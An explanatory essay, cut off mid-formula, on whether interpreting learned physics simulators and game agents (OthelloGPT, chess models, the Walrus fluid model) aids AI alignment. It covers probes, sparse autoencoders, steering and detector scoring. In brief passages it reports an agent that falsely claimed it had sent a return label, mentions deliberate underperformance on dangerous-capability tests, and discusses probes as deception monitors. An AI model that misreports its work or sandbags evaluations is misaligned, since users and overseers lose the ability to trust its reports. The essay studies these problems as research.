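# Is interpreting physical and multi-agent learned models a worthwhile investment for AI alignment?

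## Learned simulators, game agents and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers choose the layers and the training data. Training sets the constants, often billions, that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and developers can use a network without understanding it.

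Most interpretability research has looked at image classifiers and language models, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). A smaller body of work looks at networks that simulate physical systems, play games or act alongside other agents. These networks are attractive to study because researchers can check their interpretations against ground truth, an independently known correct answer that rarely exists for language models. For example, a puzzle has written rules, and a physics simulator records where every object was.

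Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The hardest cases are frontier agents, the most capable current AI systems, which act over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. People disagree about whether work on simulators and game agents helps make frontier agents safe.

### A fluid, a puzzle and a shared world

A learned simulator is a network that predicts how a physical system will evolve. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) treat a body of water as thousands of particles. The network receives each particle's position, its five most recent velocities and a code for its material. It links each particle to its neighbours within a fixed radius and passes numbers along the links for several rounds, so the effect of a push can spread. It then outputs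 an acceleration for each particle. An ordinary formula with no learned parts turns the accelerations into new velocities and positions, and the cycle repeats.

Training compares the network's predicted accelerations with the correct ones for a single step. In use, the network runs for hundreds or thousands of steps on its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate. Nobody gives it the equations of fluid motion. It may have learned something like them or something quite different that gives similar answers, and we can't tell which from accurate predictions alone.

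Game agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent outputs actions, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A common test is Sokoban, a puzzle on an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent with a design called DRC. The agent keeps three internal grids with the same layout as the board, each with 32 numbers per square, and updates them three times before each move.

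The DRC agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what the environment will do next. MuZero, by contrast, searches through futures predicted by an explicit model. A model-free agent might still have learned a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. Or it might have learned a large stock of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Skilled play could come from planning or from rules of thumb, so it doesn't prove that an agent plans or has a world model.

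Several agents can also share one environment, for example to gather resources from scattered sites. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes a general scheme in which each agent receives its own observation at every time step, perhaps along with messages from the others, and outputs an action. The agents may share all their observations throughout, use only their own throughout, or share them during training and use only their own afterwards. Interpreting a group raises questions that a single agent does not, such as which agents work as a team and how much each contributed to a success. If the agents developed their messages during training, those messages may be lists of numbers with no known translation.

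### Reading a network: activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

The same tools apply to all these models, and we can illustrate them with an invented network small enough to check by hand. The network receives a rolling ball's position along a line in two successive frames, say 4 and 7, and predicts its position in the next frame, 10. It has one internal layer of three numbers.

Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. Suppose they are (1.8, 2.4, 7). The last is the ball's current position. The velocity, 3 units per frame, is spread across the first two as 0.6 × 3 and 0.8 × 3, so no single activation equals it. Researchers say that velocity lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and nobody knows the directions beforehand. Examining activations one at a time does not help much, since many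 respond to several unrelated things.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. For the ball, they would run the network on many clips, record the activations and the true velocity each time, and fit a weight to each activation. The fit should give weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which yield the correct velocity: 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3. A probe that only computes a weighted sum like this is a linear probe. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where, and later adapted them to watch for deception or misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

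Probing has two weaknesses. A probe finds only properties that somebody thought of and could label. It also detects only correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, so the information may be present in the activations without the network using it. For example, the ball's velocity is the difference between two positions that are both in the input, so a linear probe could recover it from the raw input before the network has computed anything. Bush and colleagues therefore compare their probes with others trained directly on the picture of the board.

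A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. It needs no list of properties in advance, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives as the mark of this family of methods. The reconstruction has the form

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the dictionary, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this particular input, and $b$ is a constant offset. An encoder computes the strengths from the activations and sets most of them to zero. Training minimises

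$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(z)$$

in which the left-hand term measures the reconstruction error and $S(z)$ is a penalty for having many or strong features active at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange: a higher value gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions.

For the ball, a dictionary might have six entries: position, moving right, moving left, touching the wall, just bounced, and at rest. For the clip above, only two would be active. Their weighted sum is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 7 × (0, 0, 1), which equals (1.8, 2.4, 7) exactly, with an offset of zero. The dictionary has six entries for only three activations because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has activations in a layer, provided that each feature is rarely active.

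The equations are the same whatever the underlying network does. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to a language model, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies them to networks that encode places on the globe. Training produces features without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each feature and propose a meaning, which remains a guess until someone tests it. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will contain the concept we want. The ball's dictionary could instead have entries for "slow to the right" and "fast to the right", but no single entry for velocity.

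### Intervening: steering and ablation

To test whether a network uses what a probe or an SAE has found, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One way is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations during a run. Adding twice the velocity direction, (1.2, 1.6, 0), changes the activations to (3, 4, 7), and the probe then reads a velocity of 5. If the network uses that direction, its prediction should move from 10 to 12. If the prediction stays at 10, the probe found a direction that the network doesn't use for this prediction.

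Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network's internal state to test what depends on it. Removing the velocity direction leaves (0, 0, 7), so the network should predict 7, as if the ball were standing still. A different prediction, such as 31, would be harder to interpret. The velocity direction may have had some other job, or the edit may have produced activations unlike any in training, in which case the odd output would be weak evidence about how the network normally works. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a known problem with methods that perturb a network. Small edits with a predicted numerical effect are more convincing evidence.

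### How to score a detector

Much of the safety interest in probes is in using them as alarms. Such a probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe on the ball network is meant to warn of collisions with a wall, and researchers test it on 10 clips that end in a collision and 100 that do not.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate therefore measures what share of collisions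 the detector will catch if its users can tolerate, say, one false alarm in a hundred harmless clips.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no collisions at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that five of the 100 harmless clips show fast balls that an obstacle stops just short of the wall, and that the detector scores these five above every other clip. Every collision scores above the remaining 95 harmless clips, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch a single collision also flags all five fast balls, so recall is zero at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100% at 5%.

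False alarms are a bigger problem for agents that work over many steps, because each step is another chance for one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure the risk over a whole task. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks.

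### What alignment asks of interpretability

Developers already judge AI systems by their behaviour, including what the systems report about themselves, but these reports can mislead. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend. When the label turned out to be unreadable, the agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher for task completion than an agent that admitted the failure.

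In that case, the log of actions is enough to expose the false report, without examining the network's internals. The argument for interpretability depends on cases where the log looks normal too. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a system that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, so its log would look like a weaker system's.

As a harmless example, two versions of the ball network could give identical outputs on the thousand clips that its developers use for testing, even though one computes velocity and the other has memorised the clips. Their outputs would differ on the next new clip. More testing will distinguish them only if it happens to include an input on which they differ, but the internal difference is present on every run.

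Alignment researchers therefore need evidence, beyond a system's behaviour, about what it believes, plans or intends. These words are shorthand and do not assume that the system has a mind. A belief here is a state of the world that the network represents and acts on, and a plan is what Bush and colleagues describe. Sharkey and colleagues describe systems' goals as "the internal mechanisms that determine their action plans and actions".

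### The investment case

The alignment case for spending money and research time on interpreting simulators and game agents is indirect and has four steps.

1. Ground truth shows whether a method works. Where researchers know the correct answer, whether about the world's state, the world's law or the network's own computation, they can mark an interpretation right or wrong. This fails if the known answer tests something easier than what they need to find out.
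2. The result carries over to frontier agents, be it a method, a mechanism or a lesson about evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models can reward methods that do not generalise to settings that matter for safety.
3. It changes a safety decision. Somebody delays a release, retrains a model or installs a monitor because of what the method found, and would not have done so otherwise. In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability had so far produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in practice.
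4. It does so at a better price than other research. The same people and computers could study language models directly, or improve tests of behaviour. Critics whom Sharkey and colleagues cite complain that interpretability papers often leave out the comparison with simpler methods.

All four steps must hold, so the whole case is less likely to be right than any one step. A reader who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four about a 24% chance. A failure at the first step can still be informative, because a method that gives wrong answers about a rolling ball deserves less trust elsewhere, and finding this out on a small network takes fewer resources than on a frontier agent. But this warning is useful only if the fault also appears in the larger system, so it too depends on the second step. The following sections cover the evidence for and against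 each step.

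## How known ground truth tests an interpretability method

The first step of the investment case requires known correct answers, which simulators and games provide. But ground truth can mean three different things, and knowing one doesn't let us check claims about the others. The first is the world's state at one moment, such as which disc is on each square of a board or how fast a fluid is moving at each point. The second is the world's law, meaning the game rules or equations of motion that determine how one state leads to the next. The third is the network's own computation, the series of steps it takes from input to output.

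The rolling-ball network's world has a simple state (a position and a velocity) and a simple law (each frame, the position grows by the velocity). If the ball moves from 4 to 7, one network could predict the next position by working out the velocity, 7 − 4 = 3, and adding it to the current position, 7 + 3 = 10. Another could double the current position and subtract the previous one, 2 × 7 − 4 = 10, without ever working out a velocity. The two would agree on every clip, including new ones, so even perfect knowledge of the state and the law would not show which computation a network was using.

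A simulator or game engine needs the state of its world and the rules that govern it to run, so researchers can use both as ground truth. It doesn't show them what computation a network trained on its data performs. Simulators and game agents are therefore very good for testing methods that read the state of the world from activations, but they give only indirect evidence about methods meant to explain how a network arrives at its output. Alignment needs such explanations if, as Sharkey and colleagues hold, a system's goals are the mechanisms that determine its actions.

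### Networks with a known algorithm

To know in advance what computation an interpretation should find, researchers have to build that computation into the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One example program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and a later layer averages the marks so far. The compiler reserves a place in the activations for each variable, so an interpretation is right if it finds those two steps in those places.

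Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of their activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The original had a separate slot for each possible destination of a number, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the destination as a single quantity. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of how the network got its answers. If this can happen to a network whose algorithm the researchers wrote themselves, then the fact that a trained network obeys a known law is weak evidence about how it computes.

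In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the known algorithm but train the weights. They assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input while replacing a component's activations with those from another input. The output must change just as it would in the algorithm if the component has an assigned step, and must stay the same if it has none. This produced 86 small transformers, whose weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks.

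Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs the task. Earlier comparisons on a handful of tasks had found no significant difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. When both were scored against the known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). Language models that researchers have trained to pursue a hidden goal also provide partial ground truth.

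### Present is not the same as used

When a network has learned its own algorithm, researchers have to check an interpretation against the system's known state and the law that governs it. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also have to edit the network's activations and see how its output changes. A known law helps because it specifies what the new output should be. Suppose a researcher edits the activations of an Othello-playing network until a probe classifies one disc as white instead of black. The rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board. If the network now predicts those moves, it was using that representation. In a language model, we rarely know so precisely what should happen after an edit.

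Several groups have made edits like this to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that when these groups changed the model's internal representation of the board, the move it predicted changed too. This is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe alone, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the board to the move.

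A network can also represent the board correctly but model the game poorly. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. The model would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random games did not show these failures. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while probably relying on patterns memorised from its training games.

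### Sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

In 2024, researchers mostly compared the quality of SAEs using proxies, such as how few features were active and how well the network still performed when the network's activations were replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead used board games to provide a known ground truth.

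Karvonen and colleagues used two transformers of the same design, each with eight layers and 512 activations per position. OthelloGPT had trained on 20 million random Othello games. The other model had trained on 16 million human chess games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. Neither had received a picture of the board. The team trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each network, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features, and compared the features with yes/no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties (64 squares times 12 types of piece) and Othello has 128.

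To compare a feature with a property, they first turn the feature's strength into on or off. Feature $i$ is on for activations $x$ if its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad z_i(x) > t \cdot z_i^{\max}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

If the feature's maximum strength is 5 and $t = 0.2$, the feature is on whenever its strength is above 1. Precision and the F1 score measure how well the feature being on predicts the property. Precision is the share of "on" positions that have the property. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

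Coverage takes the best feature for each property in the set $G$ and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here is an invented example with 20 chess positions and three properties.

| Property | Positions that have it | Best feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White knight on f3 | 8 | On in exactly those 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
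| Black pawn on e5 | 10 | On in 5 of those 10 and nowhere else | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| White bishop on c4 | 4 | On in those 4 and in 8 others | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Coverage is 0.72, the average of the last column. The pawn scores badly, possibly because its best feature stands for a combination, such as a black pawn on e5 facing a white pawn on e4.

Board reconstruction asks whether the features can recover the board jointly. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find, for each feature, the properties that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any of its qualifying features is on. Writing $P_t(x)$ for the predicted board, $b(x)$ for the true one and $D$ for the test positions, the score is

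$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max_{t}\, F_1(P_t(x);\, b(x))$$

Suppose a fourth feature is on in exactly the five pawn positions that the pawn's best feature missed. Together, the two features recover the pawn every time, although coverage counts only the best one. The bishop's feature fails the precision requirement, so the bishop never appears on a reconstructed board. On a board with all three pieces, the prediction contains two of them and no false pieces, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

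Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs on how well they identified the pieces on squares. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a network of the same design with random weights.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

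The gap between the first two rows shows that the SAEs were picking up something the networks had learned. The bottom row shows that almost all the information was present in the networks, yet no SAE feature tracked the typical property well. The probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled boards, but SAEs are meant to work without labels.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the chess SAEs, in place of 0.48 and 0.85. Cao and colleagues, who reused the measures, point out that the Othello coverage calculation scores only 128 properties but divides by 192, so coverage cannot exceed 0.67. They kept the uncorrected scale so that their results could be compared with the earlier ones. If the 2024 figure of 0.52 has the same limit, it is about 78% of the maximum, and the SAEs did better on Othello than the table suggests.

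A test can also be too easy even when the true state is known. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the chess scores. When they included those pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE trained on the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer holds very little board information.

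The random-weights control reveals the same problem in some of the more strategic chess properties. These are F1 scores for linear probes and reconstruction scores for SAEs:

| Property | Probe, trained | Probe, random | SAE, trained | SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
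| Fork | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

An SAE score of 0.97 for the queen is little evidence of a discovery, because a network with random weights gets 0.95. Forks and pins are a better test because they depend on the relations between several pieces, and almost no information about them can be read from the untrained network. The SAEs recovered only a small part of what a probe could read about forks and pins, and the probes themselves were mediocre. A low probe score could mean that the network doesn't represent forks, or that it represents them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

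Even for single squares, the result depends on how researchers label the ground truth. Karvonen and colleagues recount that in earlier studies of both games, linear probes failed when researchers labelled pieces as black or white, but succeeded when they labelled them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Although the researchers knew the board perfectly in both cases, anyone who had tried only the first set of labels would have wrongly concluded that there was no linear representation of the board.

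Dictionaries with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096 on the new measures, as one would expect, but about the same on the old proxies.

### Detecting illegal moves in OthelloGPT

Most work on board-game networks concerns the state of the board. Cao and colleagues instead ask whether OthelloGPT's activations show when a move breaks the rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps nothing, or because it would be legal only for the other player.

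They first checked whether the internal board follows the trapping rule. In 1,000 cases, they compared a move that flips a particular disc with another legal move from the same position that does not. The probe's reading of the disc differed sharply between the two moves, as the rules require.

The main test used positions from legal games, replacing the next move with an illegal one and keeping all the earlier moves the same. A linear probe on the activations at that move separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. As a check, comparing pairs of legal moves gave 0.49, close to chance. A second probe classified which rule a move broke, if any, and was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which a person would find the easiest to spot.

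They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the activations at one move and the next, then compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. The distance tends to be unusually short for illegal moves. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 using raw activations and about 0.75 using SAE features. The higher figure is for the best of eight SAE designs, chosen on the same 500 games used to calculate the score, so it is probably slightly too high. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the raw-activation version caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. At that rate, an agent taking 50 legal steps would trigger about 16 false alarms.

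The drop from 0.94 to around 0.7 roughly measures how much labels help. In Othello a program can label any number of illegal moves, but nobody has a comparable supply of labelled betrayals by frontier agents. Cao and colleagues also say that their detector relies on a correlation, and they leave interventions to future work. The researchers supplied the illegal moves in these tests. OthelloGPT rarely makes illegal moves itself, and 885 of 1,000 games it generated were legal throughout. The results show that the network registers an illegal move in the game record it receives, but detecting when the network itself is about to break a rule is harder.

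### Are board games too easy?

The obvious objection is that board games make interpretability methods look better than they are. A board has 64 squares with a few possible contents each, a program can label them all, and researchers know which properties to look for. A deceptive plan has no comparable set of properties to label. Even a fluid, on which researchers have also trained SAEs, doesn't divide neatly into yes/no properties. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar worry about compiled networks, which are more likely than real ones to fit researchers' existing ideas. They recommend treating success on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

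The scores above support this. In the same chess network, linear probes score 0.98 on pieces but below 0.7 on forks and pins, so performance on the properties that are easiest to list is a poor guide to performance on the rest. The board tests are still hard enough that some methods do poorly on them. SAEs missed many single squares, and the unlabelled detector was weak.

The usual reply is that researchers can rule out a method that fails even here with little time and compute. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in their small transformers won't give faithful results on the largest language models. The tests do run quickly on modest hardware. Karvonen and colleagues trained an SAE in less than a day on one graphics processor and scored it in less than five minutes.

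The best evidence for the reply comes from even easier data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a list of 3,200. This is exactly the structure that SAEs assume, and the researchers set the dictionary size and the number of active features to the correct values. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as success. On language models, where there is no list of true directions to check against, SAEs with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

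This failure is hard to excuse, but it doesn't show that every SAE fails. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of 3,200. We can conclude with some confidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features.

A method can also fail because of a peculiarity of the testbed. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training procedure had left the networks with very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might work well on an ordinary network. Failure on a testbed is therefore a good reason to drop a method only if the testbed's peculiarities didn't cause it, and the simplest way to check is to try the method on a second testbed of a different kind.

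Known ground truth can also reveal flaws in the scores used to evaluate interpretability methods. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with known features, and scores an SAE by pairing its directions with the true ones and measuring how closely they align. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a model from this benchmark with 16,384 features to audit six scores that researchers commonly use to rank SAEs for language models. At some settings, the score for spurious correlation removal fell as true quality rose. Another score, targeted probe perturbation, got worse the longer an SAE trained on a real language model. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both. Two of the six scores could not be checked against known features, because they require concepts with a meaning in natural language, which artificial features lack.

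## What has been found inside learned models of physical systems

A simulator can supply any physical quantity at any point, so researchers can score a network trained on fluids against those quantities instead of a list of pieces on squares. Two groups have used this to look inside Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) from the Polymathic AI collaboration. Walrus receives several successive snapshots of a physical system and predicts the next one. Its training data covered nineteen scenarios from fields such as astrophysics, plasma physics and acoustics.

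Both groups focused on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. The boundary between the layers may stay smooth (laminar flow) or roll up into vortices. The simulations also follow a tracer, which the fluid carries along like a dye.

### Steering a simulated fluid

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for a direction in Walrus's activations that stands for vortices. They ran the network on shear flows with vortices and on laminar ones, and recorded the activations $a_i$ at each point $i$ in space and time. They then standardised the activations, using the mean $\bar{a}_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ at that point:

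$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Averaging $\hat{a}_i$ over the vortex runs gives $\mu_i$, averaging it over the laminar runs gives $\nu_i$, and the direction is the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \mu_i - \nu_i$$

To steer a new simulation, they added this direction to the activations at every time step:

$$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert^2 \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value subtracts the direction. They then rescaled $a'$ to the length of $a$. For example, if the activations are (3, 4), the direction is (0, 5) and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the sum is (3, 6), and rescaling it to length 5 gives about (2.2, 4.5). The activations now point more towards the vortex direction, but their length is unchanged.

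Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed the vortices as the strength increased, until the layers ran smoothly in parallel. This alone is weak evidence, because an edit that merely pushed Walrus's predictions towards zero would also keep a flow in its smooth initial state, since Walrus predicts how much each part of the picture will change. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a laminar flow. Weak steering produced small disturbances, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. An edit that only suppressed change could not have produced them.

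They found two more directions in the same way. One came from comparing flows in which the tracer spreads quickly with flows in which it spreads slowly. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The other came from comparing physically identical simulations sampled at different frame rates. Adding this "speed" direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

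The directions also had effects in three other physical systems. For these tests, Fear and colleagues mostly averaged the direction over all $N$ points in space and time:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \Delta_i$$

The averaged version pushes every point in the same way, so it can't encode a vortex in a particular place. In a fluid heated from below, adding it made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger. In a simulation of two gases with shock waves, it produced more and larger rotating features, especially along the shock fronts. The speed direction made those fronts move faster. In a chemical reaction with no fluid that could rotate, the vortex direction turned travelling spots into spirals.

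Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation that applies across different kinds of physics. A less ambitious explanation is that the direction represents a visual pattern, such as curling edges, that vortices and chemical spirals share.

### Is the steered flow physically valid?

Fear and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the steered network's behaviour and leave the question open. The network might add a realistic disturbance and then simulate its consequences correctly, it might follow altered but consistent physics, or it might only make the picture look more like a vortex. The evidence for real physics is that the pressure and velocity changed along with the tracer, and that new vortices tended to appear where a physicist would expect them.

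Other results count against it. Removing a vortex should flatten the pressure field, but subtracting the full direction inverted the field, putting high pressure where there had been low. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting the full direction both increased convection. The averaged direction avoided these problems, but in shear flow it made a smaller and less well-formed vortex even at a higher strength. Flows that were far from forming a vortex on their own needed steering so strong that it completely distorted the pressure and velocity.

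These judgements come from looking at pictures of the flow, but the known equations allow a stricter test. The fluid in these shear flows is incompressible, so as much fluid must enter any small region as leaves it. One can calculate how badly the steered velocities break this rule and compare that with how badly ordinary Walrus predictions break it. The test would be fair even if steering has pushed the flow into an unusual state, because an incompressible fluid obeys the rule even when stirred.

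### Looking for one feature among 22,528

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, instead trained an SAE on Walrus, as MacMillan and Ouellette had done with a weather model. They used a middle layer with 2,816 activations at each point on a 32-by-32 grid. Their SAE had eight times as many features (22,528), of which 32 could be active at once.

Nobody can examine so many features by hand, so the researchers ranked them by how closely they followed enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of spinning in a flow. For a two-dimensional incompressible fluid it is

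$$\mathcal{E} = \int_\Omega |\omega|^2 \, dx$$

where $\omega$ is the vorticity, or local rate of spin, and $\Omega$ is the region that the fluid occupies. If a fluid consisted of four cells of area 1 with vorticities of 2, −2, 1 and 0, its enstrophy would be 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. Squaring makes clockwise and anticlockwise spin both count as positive.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's strength over the whole grid at each time step of a reference simulation, then calculated the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy. A rank correlation is 1 if both quantities put the time steps in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best feature scored 0.85. To see what chance alone could produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and recalculated the correlations. This gave a 99th-percentile threshold of 0.30.

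According to the main text, about 10% of the 22,528 features passed, or roughly 2,250, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 6%. If the threshold lets through 1% of unrelated features, only about 225 would pass by chance, so most of the correlations are not due to chance. But because so many features pass, the test is nearly useless for picking out one meaningful feature. If exactly one feature represented enstrophy, a random choice among those that passed would find it one time in 2,250.

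Choosing the top-ranked feature is better than choosing at random, but its score of 0.85 may also mean little. Enstrophy changes smoothly as a flow develops, as do many other quantities, including how far the tracer has spread and how much time has passed. Any feature that steadily strengthens or weakens during the run will correlate with all of them. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so the threshold only rules out features that resemble random noise. A harder test would be whether a feature follows enstrophy more closely than it follows other smoothly changing quantities, in simulations where enstrophy and those quantities change differently.

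Maps of where the features were active did not resolve the question. The top-ranked feature was active along the right-hand side of a channel between two layers, and in a diagonal stripe that moved and then faded. The ten features that ranked highest across all the simulations were active in very similar regions early in two simulations with different viscosities. The resemblance disappeared later in the runs, and a third simulation showed little pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether the problem lies with Walrus, the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking. They conclude that we should be cautious about claims of what such a model has learned.

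The SAE is a plausible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) found that a standard SAE kept switching to different features as a handwritten digit moved across an image, although the digit stayed the same. The paper's own design, which gives each feature a map of where it applies, kept using the same features. This finding may apply less to Walrus, because its SAE reads each grid point separately.

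A single feature may also be the wrong thing to look for. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that predicts the flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away in a regular rhythm. Such networks can predict the right vortices at increasingly wrong times. The researchers looked for pairs of SAE features that oscillate at the same frequency but a quarter of a cycle apart, like the horizontal and vertical positions of the tip of a clock hand. Rotating a pair by an angle $\varphi$ moves the cycle forward or back without changing its size:

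$$(p, q) \;\to\; (p\cos\varphi - q\sin\varphi,\; p\sin\varphi + q\cos\varphi)$$

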